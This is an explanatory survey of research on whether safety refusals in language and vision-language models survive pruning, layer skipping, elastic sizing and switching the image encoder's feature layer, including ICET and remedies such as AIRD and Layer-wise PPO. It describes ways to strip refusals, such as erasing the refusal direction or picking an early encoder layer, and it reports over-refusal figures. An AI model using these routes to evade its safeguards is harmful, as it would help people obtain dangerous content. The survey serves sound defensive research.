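# Training refusals to hold across every subnetwork of a model

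## What is a subnetwork, and what would it mean for refusals to hold in all of them?

Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. This training, known as safety fine-tuning, comes after the model has learned its general abilities, and developers normally apply it to the complete model in its default configuration. Many people then run only part of the model. A phone maker may remove some layers to save memory, a server may stop the computation partway to save time, and an application that handles pictures may take its image data from an earlier layer of the image-processing part. When such a change leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) as they were and alters only which of them are used, the result is a subnetwork, a working model that uses only some of the larger model's layers,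 heads or neurons.

A model that refuses reliably when run in full may refuse less reliably when only a subnetwork is used. One proposed remedy is to vary the subnetwork at random during safety fine-tuning, so that the model is trained to refuse in many of them. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this by varying layers, layer sizes and image features together, though several have tried parts of this approach.

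### How a transformer comes to refuse

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector is a running state: it passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

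$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The first addition comes from attention, in which several attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from the current and earlier tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), whose neurons process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the state into probabilities for the next token.

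Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, and the state has the same length throughout, so if one layer is left out, the next can still process the state. The software raises no error, but the resulting text may or may not make sense.

Safety fine-tuning takes two main forms. In the supervised form, developers pair harmful prompts with suitable refusals and train the model to reproduce them. In the reinforcement-learning form, the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the chat model is trained to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. In their standard versions, neither form trains the model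 with parts missing.

Arditi and colleagues found a single "refusal direction" in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the model's average internal state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. When they erased that direction from the internal state, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. If some layers produce this direction and later layers turn it into the words of a refusal, a subnetwork that lacks either set of layers could in principle stop refusing while staying fluent.

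The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and it can be measured even when the prompts contain no attack. Arditi and colleagues tested complete models in their default state on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, without adversarial wording. The rate was 0.0% for Llama-2 7B and 7.0% for Qwen 7B.

### Where subnetworks come from

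Pruning is the most direct way to produce a subnetwork. Models of one or two billion parameters run on phones, laptops and cheap servers, where every parameter uses memory and energy. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) explains that deleting whole layers is attractive because the smaller model needs no special software and each deleted layer saves the memory and computation it used. Their cut to Llama-3.2-1B, for example, removes layers 12 and 13 of 16. Engineers commonly follow such a cut with healing, a short fine-tuning run that restores lost abilities. Healing changes the weights, so a healed model is strictly no longer a subnetwork of the original, though it was one before healing.

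Early exit means stopping at an intermediate layer and using that layer's output. Recurrent-depth models apply one block of weights several times in a row, and running fewer of these loops is much like exiting early. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose operator chooses the number of loops at run time. Fewer loops cost less, so a company serving the model has a commercial reason to use fewer of them.

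Some systems skip layers but still give the user the complete model's refusals. In self-speculative decoding, part of the model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the complete model then checks them. *ConfLayers* (2026), which drafts by skipping layers, is up to 1.4 times as fast as ordinary generation. The output of *SpecBound* (2026) is mathematically identical to the original model's, and the self-speculation mode in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) also emits the complete model's tokens, apart from rare near-ties in rounding. The concern is true early exit, where the shallow network's output reaches the user unchecked.

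A family of models can also be cut from one set of weights. *FlexRank* (2026) points out that device makers sell products in several tiers and generations and want a model to fit each. Google built Gemma 3n for this purpose. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that the larger version, E4B, contains the smaller E2B as a fully functional model. Developers can assemble sizes in between by narrowing the feed-forward part of each layer (from 16,384 units to as few as 8,192) and skipping some layers. Google also supplies a tool with recommended settings, which it found by testing candidates on benchmarks like MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that does not test refusals.

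NVIDIA has taken the same idea to larger reasoning models. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained so that 9- and 6-billion versions can be sliced out with no further training. This makes it a supernetwork, one set of shared weights that serves many sizes. Its successor, *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), puts 23- and 12-billion versions inside a 30-billion model, and recommends using a small version for the step-by-step thinking and a larger one to write the answer. Two subnetworks then produce a single reply together. Three sizes allow nine pairings of thinker and answerer, and testing refusals on each size alone would cover only the three in which the same size does both.

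The last route is through image inputs. A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5 has an image encoder, which is a stack of transformer layers, and a small connecting network that converts the encoder's output into vectors a language model can use. By default, the language model receives features from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page, part of the documentation for the widely used Transformers library, documents this choice as a setting called `vision_feature_layer`, with a default of -2. A programmer can change it in the configuration or pass a different value at each call.

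Builders have reasons to use a different encoder layer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, found that shallow and middle layers substantially beat deep ones at counting and locating objects, while reading text in images needs the deep layers. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared five versions of LLaVA, each built on a different encoder layer. The second-to-last layer gave the best overall score, which accounts for its popularity, but layer 18 did better on charts and at not inventing objects. In both studies the researchers trained a separate model for each choice of layer, so the results do not show that a finished model still works well when its layer is changed.

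None of these people is trying to make the model unsafe. Azizi and colleagues explicitly assume the same in their threat model, where an operator lowers the loop count to meet a cost target and then checks quality without rechecking safety, and no attacker edits the weights. Deliberate tampering is a different problem. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, rewrote the weight matrices of open models so that no layer could write to the refusal direction, and the edited models stopped refusing. An edited model is not a subnetwork of the original, so training on subnetworks doesn't guarantee that it will refuse. The distinction is less clear when someone who holds the weights deliberately searches for the subnetwork that refuses least, because they can do this without changing any weights.

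### Depth, width and feature layer

A mask is a list of which parts are switched on, and each mask picks out one subnetwork. For depth, the number of layers a model runs, the mask is a string of zeros and ones, $m = (m_1, \dots, m_L)$, with one entry per layer. If $F_l$ stands for everything layer $l$ adds to the running state, the masked model computes

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + m_l\,F_l\big(x^{(l)}\big).$$

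When $m_l = 0$, the state passes through layer $l$ unchanged. *Nemotron Elastic*, by Taghibakhshi and colleagues, uses a vector of these $m_l$ values. Width is the number of attention heads or neurons in each layer, and a width mask has one entry for each head or neuron. *Nemotron Elastic* first ranks heads and neurons by importance. Every smaller model keeps the highest-ranked ones, so each smaller model is contained in the larger ones. Gemma 3n's intermediate sizes reduce both depth and width.

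The choice of feature-extraction layer, the encoder layer whose output goes to the language model, can also be written as a mask. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, and reading layer 18 instead of layer 23 amounts to switching off layers 19 to 23. Unlike removing depth or width, which changes the network that answers, changing the feature layer alters only the image vectors that the language model receives. All 32 of the language model's layers stay in place, and the user's text reaches it unchanged. The encoder's layers all output vectors of the same size, so again nothing crashes. But the language model now receives inputs unlike any in its training, and Bachu and colleagues found that this alone makes harmful answers more likely.

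The two kinds of failure call for somewhat different training. For depth and width, training would have to make many different networks that share weights refuse. When only the feature layer changes, the same network answers each time, and it would have to learn to refuse regardless of the image vectors it receives. Success on one axis gives little assurance of success on the others.

### Stating the goal

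A model has refusal invariance if every subnetwork in a stated family refuses harmful requests at a required rate. The definition has to include the family because a 32-layer model has more than four billion possible layer masks, including the one that switches every layer off, and nobody needs a guarantee about all of them or could check one. A family might be the three sizes of Nemotron Elastic, every loop count from one to four, or every encoder layer that the software will accept.

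Call the family $\mathcal{M}$, and let $A(m)$ be the attack success rate of the subnetwork that mask $m$ picks out. With a ceiling $\alpha$ on the acceptable rate, the requirement can take an average form or a worst-case form:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} p(m)\,A(m) \le \alpha \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} A(m) \le \alpha,$$

where the weights $p(m)$ add up to one and give each subnetwork its share in the average. The worst-case form is the one that matches the words "in every subnetwork".

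The average and worst-case attack success rates can rank models differently. Suppose a model has ten subnetworks, weighted equally in the average. Nine have an attack success rate of 2% and the tenth has 82%, so the average is (9 × 2 + 82) / 10 = 10%. A second model has a rate of 12% in all ten subnetworks. The first model is better on average, 10% against 12%, but much worse in the worst case, 82% against 12%. If the tenth subnetwork is the one that fits on a cheap phone, the phone's owner gets a model that answers about four in five harmful requests.

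The average also depends on what share of users each subnetwork has. If the bad subnetwork serves half of all users and the other nine share the rest, the average rises to 42%; if it serves one user in a hundred, the average falls to 2.8%. A developer who publishes weights for download may never learn these shares, but the worst case does not depend on them.

Pruning researchers have met the same difficulty with ordinary abilities. Dhoka and colleagues report the minimum over six abilities as well as the mean, which can hide the complete loss of one ability. With two of its 16 layers removed, Llama-3.2-1B kept 43% of its score on following instructions but none of its score on calling software functions.

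Even the worst-case form of the definition allows a model to refuse every request, including harmless ones, because such a model has an attack success rate of zero in every subnetwork. Something close to this happens in practice. Azizi and colleagues gave a looped model, Ouro-1.4B, standard safety training at its full four loops and then ran it with only one loop. It gave real help with only 0.9% of harmful prompts, but it also refused 86.5% of harmless ones.

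To catch this, they take the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, subtract the share of harmless prompts that it also refuses, and call the result the refusal gap. A constant refuser scores zero, as does a model that never refuses. The one-loop Ouro model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts, which gives a gap of 11.8 percentage points, against 74.1 for the same trained model at four loops. The gap is a good alarm but too loose to serve as the goal, because a model that refuses all harmful prompts and half the harmless ones has the same gap as a model that refuses half the harmful prompts and no harmless ones. It is safer to keep the two rates apart. If $O(m)$ is the rate of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests, the second condition is

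$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} O(m) \le \beta.$$

A sensible $\beta$ would start from the complete model's refusal rate on harmless prompts, which is rarely zero. For example, the released Ouro-1.4B refuses 15% of the harmless prompts in this test at full depth.

A subnetwork that produces gibberish would pass both conditions, since it neither helps with harm nor refuses anything. This is why the definition of a subnetwork includes the word "working". Removing even a small part of a model can stop it from working. When Dhoka and colleagues removed four of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, five of the six abilities they tested fell to chance level. A mask like that does not belong in the family unless later training makes it usable.

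## Do language models still refuse after layers or weights are removed?

Language models usually refuse less after layers or weights are removed, at least among the open models researchers have tested, which have 1 to 13 billion parameters. How much less depends heavily on which parts are removed, and the evidence on why refusals drop is mixed.

### Deleting whole layers

Dhoka and colleagues deleted layers from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed the running state least. They measured the change using the cosine similarity between the state before and after each layer, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They removed two of 16 layers from both Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is 12.5% to 25% of each model's layers.

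They then tested refusal on 200 plainly worded prompts from the XSTest benchmark. Half were unsafe, and half were harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The complete models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts. After pruning, they refused 29% to 51%.

These figures count refusals and don't directly measure harm. A program searched the start of each reply for any of 27 refusal phrases, and it agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 92% of a sample of 240 replies. Nobody judged whether the other replies contained anything dangerous, and many may not have, because the pruned models had become bad at most things. None of the four kept more than 7% of its original score in maths, or more than 5% in calling software functions.

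Refusal held up better than that. The refusal gap shrank to between 29% (SmolLM2) and 64% (OLMo) of its original size. Of the six abilities in the study, only instruction following suffered less on average, after correcting the scores for guessing. A company that checked such a model's maths before release would therefore see that something was badly wrong, but one that wanted only a simple chat assistant might not check.

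### What healing brings back

Healing restored refusal much more easily than it restored maths ability. Dhoka and colleagues split one million training tokens equally among six kinds of data, one of which mixed harmful and harmless prompts. This returned the safety score to at least 96% of its original value in all four models, while maths scores recovered to between 15% and 38% of theirs.

The unpruned model generated the target answers for this training, so the pruned model relearned its behavior, including its flaws. Qwen originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones, and after the equal-share healing it refused 59% of the harmless ones. The researchers also tried an automatic planner that chose the data mix after running short trials. For Qwen, the planner allocated no tokens to the safety data, and the healed model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless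 ones.

The study's safety score barely changes between the original Qwen and the planner's version, even though refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 97% to 50% and answers to harmless ones rose from 49% to 94%. The score averages these two rates, so the original gets (97 + 49) / 2 = 73 and the planner's version gets (50 + 94) / 2 = 72. SmolLM2 showed a similar pattern, refusing 43% of unsafe and 8% of harmless prompts after one planned mix, against 75% and 21% after equal shares. How often a pruned and healed model refuses therefore depends partly on whether safety data was included in the healing.

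### Zeroing individual weights

Many engineers prune more finely, setting individual weights to zero throughout the model. All the layers, heads and neurons stay in place, so the result is not strictly a subnetwork in the sense used here, but it does show what can happen to the refusal direction when part of the computation is removed. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) studied this in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and compared pruning with quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely.

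Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights in two ways. Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights. Wanda scores each weight by $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$, its size multiplied by the strength of the signal that usually reaches it, and zeroes the lowest scorers. Measuring that signal requires sample text, for which they separately tried ordinary instructions with safety-related ones filtered out and harmful requests paired with refusals.

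Every compressed model still had a single refusal direction. Quantization barely moved that direction, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Pruning moved it, sometimes a long way. The table shows how far the direction moved and the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts, first with the prompts alone and then with an added string designed to defeat refusals.

| Model | Similarity to original direction | Plain prompts | With adversarial text |
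|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, complete | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, Wanda on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, complete | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda on refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

(The plain prompts lacked Llama-2's usual chat formatting, which may be why the complete model did worse on them than on the attacks.)

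Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones, but their numbers support this only weakly. Two of the pruned Llama-2 models have similarities of 0.34 and 0.35, yet one answers 60% of plain prompts and the other 17%. In Llama-3, the model whose direction moved less lost more of its refusals. The similarity figures are also hard to compare, because the strongest refusal direction was often at a different layer or token after pruning. In the one pruned model where it stayed in the same place, the similarity was 0.90. The choice of sample text looks like a better guide to safety, because with both models Wanda did less damage under attack when the sample text included refusals.

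They also propose a repair, called AIRD (Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction). Take the layer where the original model's refusal direction $r$ was strongest. In the pruned model, change each matrix $W$ through which that layer writes to the running state:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W.$$

The product $r^{\top} W$ picks out what the layer already writes along $r$, and the update adds a little more of it, with $\alpha$ set to 0.01 or 0.02. This is roughly the reverse of the edit Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusal. AIRD lowered most of the attack success rates, by up to 41% in relative terms, and changed accuracy on five general tasks by no more than two points. The damage was worst in the magnitude-pruned Llama-2, where AIRD lowered the rate on plain prompts by only a fifth, from 60% to about 48%, still three times the complete model's rate. Because AIRD edits the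 weights after pruning, someone has to apply it to each pruned copy.

### Skipping layers while the model runs

No published study appears to have measured refusal in an ordinary language model that stops at an early layer and gives the user the output from that layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses early exit to protect a model from misleading text supplied by users, but leaves rare, high-stakes safety violations to future work. The closest measurements come from the looped models of Azizi and colleagues, which are designed differently from most chat models.

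The evidence on layer skipping is better. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested two systems built on the 32-layer Llama-3 8B. FlexiDepth decides for each token which of layers 17 to 32 to skip, and DiffSkip skips feed-forward computation. Both add small trained components, such as the router that decides what to skip, so neither is a pure subnetwork. They also tested two versions of the model permanently shortened to 24 layers. ShortGPT deletes layers by the same criterion that Dhoka and colleagues used, and LaCo merges layers. The table gives harmful-answer rates on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and on HarmBench, whose requests are plainer, followed by refusals of harmless XSTest prompts and scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K).

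| Version of Llama-3 8B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless refused | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 8% | 4% | 4% | 67% | 70% |
| FlexiDepth | 42% | 12% | 12% | 66% | 66% |
| DiffSkip | 31% | 12% | 12% | 63% | 63% |
| ShortGPT, 24 layers | 60% | 70% | 77% | 30% | 2% |
| LaCo, 24 layers | 42% | 21% | 46% | 34% | 3% |

FlexiDepth is the most worrying case. Its knowledge score is within two points of the complete model's, so it would probably pass an ordinary quality check, but it gives harmful answers to disguised requests five times as often as the complete model. It mostly still refuses undisguised requests. On StrongREJECT, another set of undisguised requests, the harmful-answer rate rose only from 0.3% to 1.6%. A developer who tested only undisguised requests could therefore miss most of the problem.

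When Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run every layer again, its rate on WildJailbreak fell to 7.6%, about the same as the ordinary model's, so skipping layers had caused the higher rate. Most of the effect came from skipping while the model read the prompt. Restoring the skipped layers only for that stage lowered the rate to 9.6%, whereas restoring them only while the model wrote its answer left it at 36.4%. But with the layers restored only for the prompt, the model also refused 27.6% of harmless XSTest prompts.

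The ShortGPT and LaCo rows are harder to interpret. On WildJailbreak, 98% of ShortGPT's replies and 89% of LaCo's fell into repetitive loops. The automatic judge probably also misclassified replies from a model that it scored as refusing 77% of harmless prompts while answering 70% of HarmBench's harmful ones. DiffSkip also looped, in 92% of its replies, despite good scores elsewhere. FlexiDepth looped in only 4%, which makes it the cleanest comparison.

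### Where refusal sits

If refusal depended on only a few layers, a developer could make sure that every subnetwork included them. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for such layers by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They did this with two pairs of models. If the resulting hybrid began to refuse, the copied weights must have carried some of the refusal behaviour.

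Copying feed-forward (MLP) weights produced far more refusals than copying attention weights. In the Qwen-based pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. The Llama-based pair showed the same ordering. Part of the difference may be because the MLPs in these models have several times as many weights as the attention parts. Attention may still matter for refusal, since other researchers have weakened refusal by disabling a few attention heads.

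Zong and colleagues next copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, then combined the groups one by one, adding whichever helped most. Layers 8 to 11, counting from zero, were the first group added in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and prompt set.

Some of the six wins were very narrow. On one prompt set, no single group of layers in the Llama-based pair produced any refusals, so the search broke the tie by counting other safe replies. On the same prompts in the Qwen-based pair, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other groups at three refusals out of 30. The researchers also kept only prompts that the trained model refused and the untrained one answered. This filter sharpens the contrast but makes the sets unrepresentative of harmful requests in general.

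A larger check used 100 harmful prompts, filtered in the same way, and only the Qwen-based pair. Transplanting the MLP weights from layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, barely more than the 11 from the next best group, layers 20 to 23. Transplanting all the MLP weights produced 61. The groups' effects did not simply add up, since six of the seven groups together produced 64 refusals and adding the last one lowered the count to 61. The full transplant also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with one when only layers 8 to 11 were transplanted.

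The pruning experiments suggest that keeping layers 8 to 11 would not be enough to preserve refusal. Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from four models, and refusal fell in all of them, though only OLMo lost a layer in that range. Layer 8 is halfway through a 16-layer model and a quarter of the way through a 32-layer model. Matching layers by relative depth gives a similar result, with only SmolLM2 losing a layer from the region. FlexiDepth never skips a layer before the seventeenth, yet it still answers many more disguised harmful requests.

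Li and Harris offer a plausible explanation. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state at each layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and by layer 16 it scored 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the classifier still flagged the prompt at layer 20. The middle layers may detect harmful prompts while later layers turn that detection into a refusal, in which case removing either could stop the model from refusing.

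### Missing parts or general damage?

Pruning may have reduced refusals by removing particular parts of the model that refusal depends on, or by damaging the whole model, so that refusal declined along with everything else. If general damage is the cause, developers should concentrate on keeping subnetworks competent. That would not be enough if refusal depends on particular parts, because a subnetwork without them can be competent and still unsafe.

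General damage to the model is a good explanation for the results of the heavier cuts. In the four small models, refusal fell while maths and function calling collapsed, and the 24-layer versions of Llama-3 could barely produce a sensible paragraph. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, show how easily such damage can look like a specific loss of safety. They pruned LLaVA-1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images, and had another model sort its replies to harmful inputs into refusals, coherent harmful answers and gibberish. With half the weights removed, refusals fell from 39% to 22%, but harmful answers also fell, from 61% to 56%, and gibberish rose from zero to 22%. A test that only searched for refusal phrases would have recorded a large loss of safety. At 30% pruning, refusals fell less, to 32%, and harmful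 answers rose slightly, to 64%.

The same researchers tested whether particular components matter more for refusal than others. They ranked the model's components by their measured effect on refusal and pruned only the top 30. Refusals fell to 32.5%. Pruning 30 random components gave almost the same result, 32.6% on average over ten trials. This is evidence against refusal depending on a small, fixed set of components, at least in a model that initially refused only 39% of harmful inputs.

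But general damage cannot explain why FlexiDepth lost a great deal of safety while losing little general ability, or why it matters so much which layer is missing. Li and Harris tested the effect of restoring a single skipped layer while FlexiDepth read the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50% to 22%, while restoring layer 32 changed nothing. These percentages fit a set of only 32 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of nine prompts in 32 is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers also trained a new router to take safety into account when choosing layers, without changing the model's original weights. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from FlexiDepth's 42% to 30%, with less computation. Removing the right weights can even strengthen refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), selective pruning raised one model's refusal rate from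 55.7% to 93.2%.

Quantization allows a cleaner test because researchers can compare rounding with random changes to the weights of exactly the same size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made this comparison in two small models. Rounding Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits lowered its compliance with disguised harmful requests from 45.0% to 34.8%. Six copies with shuffled or random errors of the same size averaged a drop of 1.1 points, which is within the noise. Rounding had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, while the random copies again averaged almost no change.

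Loss of general quality did not predict these shifts. The 4-bit format that most disturbed Qwen's word predictions did not change its refusals. Movement along the refusal direction also predicted the shifts poorly. Kaya's result applies to pruning only by analogy, because rounding changes every weight slightly while pruning deletes some. Refusals in individual random copies of Llama also shifted by as much as seven points in either direction, so random damage can still matter to someone running one of those copies.

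The evidence suggests that cuts to a model can stop it refusing in two ways. Heavy cuts break the model as a whole, including its ability to refuse. Lighter cuts can leave it fluent and knowledgeable but interrupt a process that runs through many layers, some of which matter much more than others. For training on random subnetworks, the number of missing layers is therefore a poor measure of how hard it will be to preserve refusal under a given mask. Two masks that each remove a single layer can have very different effects on refusal, and a developer can't tell which is worse from a knowledge test.

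## Why do refusals fail when image features come from a different encoder layer?

Safety training probably teaches a language model to refuse only when it receives one kind of image vector, and a different encoder layer produces another kind. Bachu and colleagues call this failure to refuse the "Image enCoder Early-exiT" (ICET) vulnerability. They described it first in *Unfair Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) and more fully in the 2025 paper, and found it in the open models LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2. They also trained models to refuse when given features from other layers, which prevented many harmful answers but far from all. The method handles one layer at a time.

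### A harmful request with a harmless picture

The model they studied most closely was LLaVA-1.5, whose 24-layer encoder passes its output through a small connecting network, the projector, to a language model called Vicuna-7B. If $E_l(x)$ is the encoder's output for picture $x$ after $l$ layers, $P$ is the projector and $q$ is the text, the reply is

$$y = \text{LM}\big(P(E_l(x)),\, q\big).$$

Normally $l$ is the default layer. The researchers varied $l$ across the encoder and kept everything else the same, including the projector, which had been trained to convert only the default layer's output.

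Each test prompt combined a harmful request with an unrelated, harmless picture, such as a city skyline or a sunflower, so all the harm was in the text. For one test set, Bachu and colleagues took ten requests about weapons, drugs and sexual harassment from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. They added phrases like "in this city" to connect the requests loosely to a picture, then paired them with ten pictures to make 100 prompts. Because the test set used only ten requests, another ten might have given noticeably different results.

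Given a picture of a skyline and image features from its default encoder layer, LLaVA-1.5 refused to explain how to make a bomb. With features from layer 9 or layer 15, it began to give instructions. Even a small change of layer can matter. The model refused another request by default but complied when given features from layer 22, one layer before the usual default of 23.

The researchers measured harm in four ways. Llama Guard, a language model trained for the task, classified every reply as safe or unsafe. Three volunteers rated a smaller sample without knowing which setting had produced each reply. Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored how toxic the wording was, and a reward model's score estimated how much people would prefer the reply. The table shows averages for LLaVA-1.5 on the 100 prompts, before any extra training.

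| Encoder layers | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (volunteers) | Toxicity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 75.4% | 29.5% | 8.2 | 0.57 |
| Middle (9–16) | 70.0% | 55.1% | 12.9 | –0.34 |
| Late (17–24) | 48.5% | 66.0% | 11.0 | –0.52 |

The early layers are the most dangerous by Llama Guard's count and the late layers the least, and Bachu and colleagues concluded in the 2024 version that late layers are better aligned. But the early layers are the least harmful by all three other measures. One likely reason is that a language model given early-layer features sometimes writes incomplete or incoherent replies, which would not much help someone who wants to do harm.

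The volunteers' ratings are good evidence that the model gives harmful answers when its image features come from middle or late layers, but the percentages are rough. Each volunteer rated 200 replies across two test sets, three groups of layers, and the model before and after training, which is about 17 replies for each combination if the researchers divided them evenly. The volunteers did agree closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

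Measuring how much the change of layer adds also requires the attack success rate at the default layer. Bachu and colleagues plot a rate for each layer but print numbers only for groups of layers, and the default belongs to the late group. In the 2024 version of their paper, no late layer exceeded 33% as judged by Llama Guard, so the default's rate should have been no higher than that. However, the late-layer average was 21% in that version and 48.5% in the 2025 version. The average toxicity scores in the two versions are almost identical, which suggests that the replies were the same and only the judging had changed.

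Llama 3.2 was much safer in the 2024 tests. Its harmful-answer rate averaged 13.7% with image features from the first ten encoder layers, 0.4% with the middle ten and 1.3% with the last twelve. One early layer raised the first average by reaching 58%, while the other nine averaged under 9%.

### Image vectors that safety training never covered

Bachu and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between training and use. During safety training, the image vectors always come from the default layer, so the language model learns to refuse harmful requests combined with vectors of that kind. The same request combined with vectors from another layer is an out-of-distribution input, which puts the model's internal state in a region that safety training never reached.

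Image vectors can affect how LLaVA responds to a request even when the text is harmful on its own, because the picture comes before the text in the prompt. Through attention, the model's internal state at each word of the request depends partly on the image vectors. By the time the model chooses the first word of its reply, unfamiliar image vectors may have shifted the state that would otherwise have led to a refusal.

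Work on ordinary image inputs supports this explanation. *Unraveling Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision Language Models* (2025) traces the loss of refusals in vision-language models to the way image and text vectors are joined, which moves the language model's hidden states away from those it was trained to handle. The researchers estimated the direction of this shift and pulled the states back while the model was running. This restored much of the lost safety, with no training and no drop in general performance on two benchmarks, so the shift is probably a cause of the failure. But the study looked at the effect of adding images, not of changing the encoder layer, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

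*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports a related pattern for harmful pictures. After the projector, the vectors for pictures that got past a model's refusals were further from the language model's representation of unsafe ideas than the vectors for pictures it refused. The gap was small in the language model's first layers and large by its last. The model seems to fail to detect the harm in these pictures. This cannot fully explain Bachu and colleagues' results, because their pictures were harmless and the danger was in plain text.

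Another possibility is that the language model can't make sense of its image input and is generally impaired. The same alternative explanation made the heavier pruning experiments hard to interpret. It fits the early layers, whose features occasionally led to incoherent replies, but it doesn't fit the later ones well. With features from layers 11, 17 and 21, LLaVA-1.5 gave fluent, reasonable answers to harmless questions, such as why a cow was lying down. It also wrote fluent harmful answers with features from middle and late layers. FlexiDepth, the layer-skipping version of Llama-3, also kept most of its abilities while refusing less.

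Both explanations may be partly right. Features from layer 22 resemble those from layer 23 more than features from layer 3 do, because each layer only adds to the state it receives. Features from a very early layer might therefore disrupt refusal the most but also make the model too incoherent to give useful help, while those from a middle or late layer might disrupt refusal and still leave the model able to help. That would explain why the volunteers found the fewest harmful replies at the early layers.

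Llama 3.2's results suggest that safety training with images can carry over to encoder layers not used in that training. Bachu and colleagues point out that Llama 3.2 was safety-trained on both text and images, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 only the language model was safety-trained. If that explains the difference, training at one layer protected Llama 3.2 at all but a few early layers. The two models also differ in their encoders, language models and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

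### How Layer-wise PPO works

Bachu and colleagues' remedy, Layer-wise PPO (L-PPO), is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that the image vectors come from layer $l$. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard algorithm for this kind of training.

The training changes only LoRA adapters and keeps the encoder, the projector and the language model's original weights frozen. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the language model's weight matrices. Bachu and colleagues used adapters of rank 8, which means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The training ran on two to four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

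Each round begins with a picture and a request from RedTeam 2K, a collection covering 16 kinds of misuse. The encoder processes the picture up to layer $l$, and the language model generates a reply one token at a time. The reward model then scores the reply.

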